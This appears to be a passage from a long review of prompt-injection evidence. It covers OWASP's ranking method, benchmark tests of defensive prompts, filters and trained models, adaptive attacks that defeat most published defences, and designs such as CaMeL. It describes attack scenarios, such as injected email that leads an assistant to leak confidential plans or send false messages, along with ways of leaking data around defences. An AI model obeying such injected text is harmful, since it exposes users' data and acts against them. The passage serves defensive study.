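The method repeats the calculation 16,000 times with different plausible values because the incident rates and the expert ranking are both uncertain. Prompt injection ranked in the top three in 99% of the repetitions and sensitive information disclosure in 95%. Prompt injection came first overall, but the ranges overlapped, and Lambros and Wilson report the two as joint leaders with "no method-independent first place". Prompt injection's third year at number one therefore depends partly on the choice to use z-scores instead of ranks. The two methods nearly agree on the rest of the list.

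Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP said prompt injection would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone. After correcting for classification errors, Lambros and Wilson estimate that it ranks twelfth out of 20 candidates, but their 90% credible interval runs from fourth to eighteenth, so a place in the top ten is well within the range.

The estimate also seems to leave out some cases that the final list counts as prompt injection. Cross-modal safety bypass, one of the four narrower candidates, covers attacks through images, video or audio. It had its own place in the ranking of 20, but Respan reports that OWASP merged cross-modal attacks into prompt injection. The blending method adds a merged risk's incident rate to its parent's, so prompt injection probably entered the final calculation with a higher rate than its twelfth place suggests. Some of the added incidents may not be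 prompt injection in any ordinary sense, because the classifiers had trouble telling cross-modal bypass from deepfakes and misinformation.

### What the records contain

The project collected 7,714 records from four public databases. CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV list software vulnerabilities, while AIAAIC collects news about harms and controversies involving AI. Classifiers could assign a usable label to 6,639 records, 6,297 from the vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC.

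About 95% of the labelled "incidents" are therefore vulnerability reports, and Lambros and Wilson do not count how many of these flaws attackers later exploited. The remaining 5% are closer to real incidents, although a controversy does not have to involve an attack or even an LLM.

The classifiers' consensus put 2,394 of the labelled records out of scope, meaning that they don't involve the risks on the list. That leaves 4,245, or 55% of the total that OWASP collected. Most of the out-of-scope records can't be real AI harms, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people or hiring tools that discriminate, although Lambros and Wilson describe them that way. Only 342 labelled records came from the harm database, so at least 2,052 of the out-of-scope records must have come from the vulnerability databases. A likelier explanation, which the paper also gives, is that the search terms picked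 up anything mentioning "AI" or "machine learning".

The classifiers also filed 863 records under weaponised LLM abuse. Lambros and Wilson attribute this number to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation, but the same arithmetic casts doubt on that explanation. At least 521 of the records came from vulnerability databases, which are unlikely to include many deepfakes.

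Vulnerability databases are also a poor place to look for prompt injection. In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), Lambros explains that a CVE entry describes a particular flaw in a particular version of a product. A successful injection often has no faulty version and no patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. OWASP officially attributes the low count to defenders stopping many attacks. Either would lower the count, and the corpus can't be used to distinguish between them.

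Nobody knows how many applications the corpus of LLM records covers, so it also can't be used to calculate what share of applications has a given flaw. That calculation is possible for OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications when the number of tested applications is known, because companies contribute data about the applications they have tested. CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* (2017) reported that OWASP already had data on 114,000 applications for the 2017 edition, and Respan puts the figure for the current edition at more than 2.8 million.

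### How the project checked its classifiers

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each record and assigned it to one of the 20 candidate risks or marked it out of scope. Lambros and Wilson then measured precision, the share of records filed under a risk that belong there, and recall, the share of records belonging to a risk that the classifier finds.

Precision was 93% for prompt injection and supply chain but only 31% for hidden context exposure and 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses. In the simplest form of correction, the true number of records is

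*records filed* × *precision* ÷ *recall*.

Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate statistical model that also carries the uncertainty through to the ranking. The model still requires values for precision and recall, which they mostly had to assume for the AIAAIC records. All 323 dedicated precision checks used vulnerability records, so the model started from an average precision of 50% for the AIAAIC records. For 16 of the 20 candidates, it also started from a recall of roughly 1%, because nobody had measured recall. With those assumptions, the simple formula turns ten filed records into an estimated 500.

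This makes the result for misinformation hard to interpret. It ranked second in the data, with an interval from first to fifth, but thirteenth in the vote, the widest gap of any entry. Respan reports that the project leaders asked readers to consider this entry carefully. Some vendors have treated the gap as evidence that security teams underrate misinformation. Lambros and Wilson are more cautious, because the result relies on AIAAIC records whose precision has not been measured. They say this entry's rank is the most likely to change with a better corpus.

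For a more thorough check, one reviewer labelled 1,200 records by hand. The reviewer chose a label from the text alone, then saw the three models' votes and chose a final label. The first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time (about 900 records), but the final label differed in only 553. So the reviewer changed at least 350 or so labels to match the models after seeing their votes. Some of those changes were probably right, but they mean the final labels are not fully independent of the models they are supposed to check. No second reviewer labelled the records, so we also don't know how often two people would agree.

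The paper describes the classifier somewhat inconsistently. In the description above, the models can mark a record out of scope. In a later test, the classifier behind the 2026 incident ranking assigns every record to a risk, including the roughly 38% of the hand-labelled set that fit none. Lambros and Wilson argue that the resulting errors change the counts but not the ranking.

That later test compared the 2026 classifier with four other models, under rules fixed in advance. The 2026 classifier scored 0.863 on balanced accuracy, where about 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the others scored between 0.691 and 0.744. Its ranking closely matched the one from the hand-labelled records, with a correlation of 0.918. The test suggests that the order of the incident data does not depend much on which of these classifiers one uses. Lambros and Wilson go further and conclude that the expert ranking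 is "robust", but the experts voted without a classifier, so changing the classifier could not have altered their ranking. The four other models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better.

Lambros and Wilson compared the ranking from the vote directly with the ranking from the data and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when it is perfect, so the two rankings may agree moderately or no better than chance. Lambros wrote in the RockCyber post that rankings are a poor way to allocate money, and that a company's data about its own exposure should count for more.

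Even a perfect corpus of this kind would provide little evidence that OWASP's recommendations work. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders believe they now have evidence for their main advice, which is to limit what a manipulated model can do. The records may show which flaws people report most often, but they don't compare applications that follow the advice with applications that don't.

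Outsiders can check much of this work. Lambros and Wilson published their code, the labels and all 1,200 hand-reviewed records, but tracing a label to its source is difficult because the records have internal numbers instead of their original database identifiers, and 497 have no text. Sarker and Imran (2026) collected a smaller sample of 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention LLM components. They labelled 100 of them by hand with OWASP's categories to find out whether ordinary vulnerability reports capture LLM risks adequately.

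### Expert opinion and public consultation

Two OpenSSF working groups wrote the foundation's guide to coding assistants from expert opinion and the literature, much of which documents the problem of insecure code. The guide quotes Mark Vero and colleagues, who could exploit about half of the correct programs each model wrote, and Neil Perry and colleagues, whose participants were more likely to write insecure solutions if they had an AI assistant.

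The guide has less evidence for its remedy. It quotes Hao Yan and colleagues, who found that newer models can use security hints to write safer code. It does not cite a test of its own sample text, which combines dozens of instructions. A hint that helps on its own may help less in a long list. OpenSSF treats the guide as open to revision and asks readers for feedback.

NIST and ETSI have more formal procedures. NIST normally publishes a draft for public comment before finalising it. ETSI sends a draft European Standard to national standards bodies, which collect comments and cast weighted votes. Consultation can expose unclear wording, impractical duties and overlooked risks, and it lets the companies that will have to comply object. But a provision can pass every round of comments without anyone having tested whether it stops attacks.

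Some texts also contribute to several documents, which makes agreement between those documents even weaker evidence. OWASP's AI Exchange, which is separate from the LLM list, has offered its drafts as input to work on the EU AI Act, to two international standards on AI security and privacy, and to the LLM list.

### Sponsors and vendors

Security companies help fund and write OWASP's work on LLMs. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors for its GenAI Security Project: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. Palo Alto Networks says in the same announcement that it contributes to the Top 10. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. The project publishes a directory of AI security products.

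These companies see attacks and failures that outsiders do not, so a list written without them would probably be less well informed. They also profit when customers worry about the risks their products address. The 2026 list's central advice is somewhat reassuring on this point, because a company can remove an unnecessary permission without buying anything. Commercial interest could more easily influence the ranking of the risks, because three-quarters of it depends on a vote with few participants.

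OWASP has had concerns about vendor influence before. In late 2015, members of its board met the leaders of its Benchmark project, which scores security-testing tools, and representatives of a vendor involved in it. The board was worried about the vendor's marketing and the project's neutrality. OWASP (2016) reports that it then planned new review criteria that would require a project to be independent of vendors before advancing from "Incubator" to "Lab" status. Funding remained contentious. According to Dark Reading, OWASP's founder Mark Curphey won a seat on the 2023 board after campaigning for a funding model closer to that of the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF, which work with donors to support projects.

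Readers cannot learn who votes in a project's surveys from a rule about who controls the project. Lambros and Wilson's paper does not name the employers of the 29 practitioners, so readers cannot check whether people who sell a defence ranked the risk it addresses higher than others did.

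## Tests of prompts, filters and model training against prompt injection

Unlike OWASP's records, laboratory tests can compare applications with and without a defence, but only against the attacks that the testers try. Most of these tests examine defences meant to stop a model from obeying injected text, and restrictions on tools and data need a different kind of test.

### How the three families of defence work

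Defensive prompting includes spotlighting and sandwiching. Spotlighting is a version of the technique David C discusses, marking outside text. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model reads its real task last. Both rely on the model to prioritise the developer's instructions.

A filter is usually a small separate model, called a classifier, that reads each document or tool result before the main model does. It scores how likely the text is to contain an injection, and the application discards any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Some detectors use a hidden check instead of a score. DataSentinel, for example, gives a model a secret word to repeat while it reads the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the text has probably diverted it.

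In the third family, developers train the main model on examples that contain injections and reinforce responses that carry on with the user's task. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are two published versions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger one at OpenAI, in which an attacking model and several defending models train together. Training rewards the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks, so the attacks get harder as the defenders improve.

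### From attempts to an attack success rate

Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chat. Each test case pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The tester puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and runs the agent. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that a program then inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the email was sent or the money moved. A run does not count as a successful attack if the agent only says it will send the email. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

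Two reports on the same model can give different attack success rates if one counts single attempts and the other counts whole scenarios. When Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 with an automated method, about 5% of attempts succeeded, but in 30% of the task pairs at least one of four attempts did. (If exactly 5% of those same attempts had succeeded, at most 20% of pairs could have had a success, so the two figures probably average over different runs.)

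A low rate is also easy to achieve by making the agent useless, since an agent that refuses to read email can't be misled by one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, therefore report three measures:

- the attack success rate;
- utility under attack, the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task;
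- benign utility, the share of user tasks it completes when nobody is attacking.

The main drawback of filters is false alarms. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present, so every alarm was false. The PIGuard filter flagged 29.5% of the tool results, including a bank's confirmation that a password had been updated. Because a typical task involves several results, these alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

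Raising a filter's detection threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more attacks. With false alarms held at 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data, which largely explains the gap. The best of the fifteen detectors, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in a second agent benchmark, and its training data overlapped with neither. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. If one tool result in a thousand contained an injection, a detector that performed as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo would raise about twelve false alarms for each correct one.

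False alarms also depend on what the filter reads. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of the short tool results in Liu's test. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which uses long documents, it flagged 75% of harmless inputs in a paper-reviewing task and 95% in an email-summary task. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes harmless text about security, which can resemble an attack. Two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47% of the hardest harmless examples. About a third of the wrongly flagged texts scored above 0.9, so no sensible threshold would have let them through. A team choosing a filter would learn more from testing it on its own documents than from benchmark scores.

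### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same attack text against every defence. Security researchers have long preferred adaptive tests, in which the tester studies the defence and revises the text to get past it, because a real attacker can do the same.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences, covering prompts, filters and model training, against both fixed attacks and attacks adapted to the defences. They used 100 test cases and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Without any defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 56% of the time against Vicuna and 9% against Llama3. Most of the defences lowered those rates, and training brought Vicuna's down to 12%. Every defence let through more than half of the adapted attacks. A filter that had caught 61% of the fixed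 attacks caught only 1% of the adapted ones on one model and 10% on the other.

Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the internals of the model and the defence. Anyone can have that access to an open model, but outsiders don't have it for a model that a company runs on its own servers. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks tuned on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. The Zhan experiment therefore shows that the defences were weak against an attacker with full access, but it is less informative about an outsider attacking a commercial product. It also did not measure how the defences affected normal use.

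### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known test of this kind is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, which later appeared at USENIX Security 2026. The paper tests twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten address prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from the model.

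The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Among the trained models, MetaSecAlign's attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and the attack on StruQ worked in every case tested. The attackers also got past DataSentinel's hidden check every time. Attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers succeeded at least 96% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues give the most detailed results for the seven defences that can be added to different models. The table shows these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with the adaptive result for GPT-5 Mini. MELON, another hidden check, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls from the two runs.

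| Defence | Family | User tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | Prompt | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
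| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. The two prompt defences barely reduced that share, but they stopped almost no attacks.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is a little smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The paper reports that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompt defences, but that figure comes from testing Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini, 28% of fixed attacks got past Spotlighting, so a fixed test would have exposed its weakness there.

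The GPT-5 Mini results also complicate the conclusion that prompt defences offer no improvement. Spotlighting was associated with a fall in the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, which is large for a test of 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues warn that results vary a lot between runs of their search, so the difference may be partly due to chance. They expect that a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

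The training result is easier to interpret, because MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B and the paper tests both. Training lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 35% to 5%, but that of adaptive attacks only from 100% to 96%. It also raised the median number of tries a successful attack needed from 14 to 37. On Gemini, PIGuard raised the median from 13 to 46. These increases matter if a live application would notice or block someone after dozens of failed tries. The test attacker had up to 800 tries per scenario and could see the filters' confidence scores, which an ordinary outsider could not. However, an attacker can still practise privately on the filters that are free to download.

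### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for AgentDojo scenarios and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. They beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people because hundreds of them could try each scenario. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

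The success rate per submission was much lower and did not always fall when a defence was present. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. On another task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model so much easier to fool. Participants chose their own challenges and how often to submit, so those who attacked the defended version may have been more skilled or more practised.

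### Single attempts and repeated ones

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much attackers gain from making repeated attempts and seeing the replies in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference. It has 21 scenarios, such as a model that must protect a password or judge a research paper. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker and defender in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender did not.

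| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures are from the newest version of the paper. The conference abstract gives an earlier range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, so it would probably have been higher in a longer contest.

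To test whether the increase came simply from having fifteen chances, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts without any memory of the earlier ones. These attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers with memory won 13 of 36. So on those three scenarios, at least, the attackers succeeded by learning from the replies. In a separate comparison, letting the defender remember the conversation reduced the attacker's success from 57.4% to 31.5%. An attacker who can open a new session for each attempt avoids that disadvantage.

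The benchmark also includes a small test of defensive prompting, in which Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the model to prefer its original task when later material contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. Most of the improvement came from two scenarios in which the attacker claimed false authority, where successes fell to zero. In the password scenario, 18 of 45 attacks succeeded both with and without the paragraph. A defensive prompt may therefore help only against the kind of attack it describes. The scenarios had no real tools, so the results cover only what the model wrote or decided, not actions it carried out.

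### What a result of zero means

Several of these tests recorded no successes for some defence or scenario. Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing that result is (1 − *p*)^100. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

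A test with no successful attacks in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. For larger tests, the upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Jain and colleagues recorded no successes in 45 contests in each of their two false-authority scenarios, which gives an exact upper bound of about 6.4% for each scenario.

The bound applies only to attacks like those tried. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, allowing the attacker 150 tries in each, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind paper from November. Attacking agents running on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in none of the scenarios, so the calculation above gives an upper bound of 3% for similar scenarios and the same attacker. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios, and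 in 34 once they could use their full budget of 320 tries.

These scenarios were also demanding because Kurakin and colleagues asked the model to make harmless but irrelevant tool calls, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task. A model might refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, but it has no such reason to refuse here. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. The 34% therefore measures how well the model keeps to its user's instructions, rather than the failure rate of Google's products.

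The other assumption is that the attacks are independent. A hundred rewordings of one attack may all fail for the same reason, in which case they count for much less than a hundred independent trials. This makes it hard to interpret the strongest result without failures among these tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. An output filter written as ordinary application code had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Dividing 3 by 15,000 gives an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, but one automated attacker developed these attacks from its own earlier ones, so they were not independent. Secrets are also relatively easy for a program to detect, because the developer knows in advance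 what must not appear in the answer. A program checking for misleading summaries has nothing so definite to look for.

### Defences published in 2026

More researchers now test their own defences against adaptive attacks. RETA, a method developed by He and colleagues, trains models to reason before each tool call about whether the call serves the user's task. They tested it against six adaptive attacks in 40 AgentDojo cases. The average attack success rate was 2.9% (7 of 240 runs) on one small model and 3.75% on another.

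Those adaptive attacks may have been fairly weak. On the first model without any defence, they succeeded 32.1% of the time on average, slightly less than the fixed attacks (33.3%), although the two sets of cases differed. MetaSecAlign's method let through only 12.5% of the adaptive attacks in this test, compared with 96% in the test by Nasr and colleagues, who used a much larger model and a different attack. "Adaptive" evidently covers attackers of very different strength, so a low success rate means little without the same attacker's rate against an undefended model. Under adaptive attack, the first model completed fewer of its users' tasks with RETA (55.8%) than with MetaSecAlign (69.2%).

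*MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages and keeps the rest of the document. Its developers used full knowledge of the filter to design an attack, which succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of question-answering documents and 23.2% on another. They tried only one design, and a different attacker might find a better one.

*RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method, claims robustness only against fixed attacks. It also tests an adaptive attack tool, but for most combinations of model and defence the tool never found a partial success to build on. The paper does not report this as a good result, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

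As of early December 2026, no one appears to have independently tested RETA, MINE or RAISED against adaptive attacks, although MINE was only weeks old. Independent tests have mostly covered older defences. *PISmith* (2026) re-tested seven prompt defences and filters on 13 benchmarks. Given ten tries, its attacker succeeded in at least 99% of cases against three of the four preventive defences and in 63% to 96% against the three filters. *PIArena* (2026) provides a common platform for testing defences and applies it to eight published ones. For agents that browse the web, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines a separate attack for each defence, which it found earlier evaluations had done only partly or not at all.

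Re-testing is slow partly because researchers tend to withhold their attack code, so the next team has to build its own attacker. Kurakin and colleagues accept withholding code as a legitimate precaution against misuse. The only open-source adaptive attack they could reproduce succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its external defences switched on. A version of their own attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 within 25 tries, so a developer who tested with only the open-source attack would underestimate how vulnerable the system is.

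OpenAI has a strong attacker and can train models against it. Wallace and colleagues used this attacker in training GPT-5.6, and say that robustness "remains far from solved". Outsiders can test the finished model. The rates that developers publish for released models are separate evidence.

### Defences against ordinary attackers

A defence that a determined expert can defeat may still be worth having if it stops simpler attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that filters can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", and the prompt injection attempts that researchers have found on public websites tend to be simple.

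Fixed tests provide some support for this view, mainly for filters. In *PISmith*, one well-known fixed attack succeeded 85% of the time with no defence, 12% to 25% with the three filters, and 76% to 83% with two kinds of defensive wording. The filter that blocked the most also reduced accuracy on normal tasks from 74% to 55%. A company might accept that loss for an agent that can make payments but not for one that summarises news.

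The attacks in fixed tests may not resemble what ordinary attackers send. Filters may also do well because their developers trained them on examples similar to those in the tests, as Liu found with PIGuard. Adaptive tests show what a capable attacker can eventually achieve, but not how many attackers are able or willing to make hundreds of attempts. The human competition comes closer to a mixture of skill levels, but its participants were volunteers who competed for prizes and could see the agent's reasoning live. To estimate how many common attempts a defence stops, researchers would have to test it on a representative sample of real attempts.

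The difference between experts and ordinary attackers may also matter less than it does for locks, because text is easy to copy. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks unchanged, the sequences worked again in 125 of 186 trials on the same model and in 44 of 372 on a different model. Someone with no skill could therefore reuse an expert's attack on the same model with a fair chance of success, at least until the developer changed something. Capable models may narrow the gap further. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, replacing Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker raised the success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash from 21% to 69%, and the change required no extra skill from the person running the attack.

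## Designs that limit what a deceived system can do

The success of adaptive attacks supports the advice of OWASP and David C to plan for a misled model and limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this advice into a rule for agents. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. This defence does not depend on the agent recognising the attack.

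### What a misled email assistant can do

An attacker can email hidden instructions to a user whose assistant can search the mailbox, send messages to anyone and delete messages. If the assistant obeys the instructions, it can find confidential plans in older mail and send them to the attacker, write to the user's contacts in the user's name, or delete a warning before the user sees it.

Now suppose the mail server lets the assistant write only to colleagues. The assistant can no longer email the plans to the attacker, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can still do other harm. It can ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert, and the request will come from a genuine internal account. It can also delete mail and give its user false summaries. Its message to the coworker may contain another injection, and if the coworker's assistant can email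 outsiders, the attacker may still get the plans.

The restriction also stops the assistant from answering customers. The company could let it draft mail to outsiders for the user to send, but a misled assistant might hide private data in invisible characters, which even a careful user could miss. An assistant that can only read mail is safer still, because the main remaining harm is a false summary, but it leaves all the writing and filing to the user.

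Removing tools does not always help this much, because tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that can only search for files and move them. An injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### Six ways to separate reading from acting

Least privilege determines which tools an agent has, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six patterns that control which text can influence how the agent uses those tools.

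| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside data, and cannot add any later | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a second step combines the answers | Get its own document misclassified |
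| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Change the value that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The application turns the user's request into a database query, for example, then removes the request from the context | Affect the query, but not the wording of the answer |

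Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications. They expect an email assistant to lose little by planning in advance, because the contents of an email should rarely determine which actions it takes. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, however, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks the assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. They consider such tasks, in which untrusted text has to influence the action, the deepest unsolved problem for these designs.

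### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines the code-then-execute pattern with tags that record where each piece of data came from. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues illustrate CaMeL with a request that requires finding Bob's email address in a team chat and sending him the time of a meeting.

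1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the chat. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends the meeting time there.
2. The interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
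3. The quarantined model reads the chat and returns an address. It has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answer in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
4. The interpreter passes the tags on, so the address counts as untrusted because the chat does.
5. Before each tool call, a policy (a small function that developers write in advance) checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

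Suppose an application runs a fixed program that finds Bob's address in a chat and sends him a meeting time. If an attacker posts an instruction in the chat to send the company's passwords to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. But if the attacker posts a false message that Bob has a new address, the program sends the meeting time to the attacker. A policy can prevent this by refusing any recipient that came from an untrusted source. However, Bob's real address came from the same chat, so the policy refuses that too, and the application has to ask the user or give up.

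Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the property that CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity. Let *u* be the user's request, *e* the descriptions of the tools and their environment, and *d* the data that the tools return. The privileged model *P* writes a program

*π* = *P*(*u*, *e*),

and the tool calls that take place are *π*(*d*). An attacker who controls part of *d* can change the values in those calls and can influence which of the program's existing branches runs. The attacker cannot add a new action, because *P* never receives *d*. This is true however persuasive the injected text is, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

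The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the interpreter works correctly. The request is no longer trustworthy if the user pastes in text from a malicious website. Protection against false data also requires suitable policies and accurate tags. Narisetty and colleagues found that the rules for assigning the initial tags were under-specified in every system of this kind they surveyed.

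Information can also leak around the tags, and Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two such leaks in CaMeL. In one, the attacker triggers an error and learns something about private data from whether the program stops. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies another weakness, which Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss. The interpreter sometimes leaves a value tagged as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. CaMeL also does not try to prevent misleading text, so it can give a user a false summary of a doctored document without breaking its guarantee.

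### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues count 40 user tasks in the office workspace, 21 in team chat, 20 in travel and 16 in banking.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the text fragments that models process and providers charge for) and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

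The share of completed tasks depends heavily on which model writes the programs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's published results for two other models.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banking tasks completed | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Workspace tasks completed | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Team chat tasks completed | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel tasks completed | 1.4% | 74.3% |
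| Successful attacks, all areas | 0 of 963 | 1 of 963 |

The one successful attack may still be consistent with the guarantee. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the attacker's goal is achieved, and false data can sometimes achieve that goal through an action the system had already planned.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a much lower completion rate for CaMeL than the published 77%. It tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the original benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation and the choice of model may each account for part of the gap between the two CaMeL results. The tests agree much more closely on CaMeL's security than on how many tasks it can complete.

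AgentDojo also happens to suit systems that plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way. They built a benchmark of 60 longer tasks that all require such revision and include helpful outside instructions, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Defences that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of these tasks.

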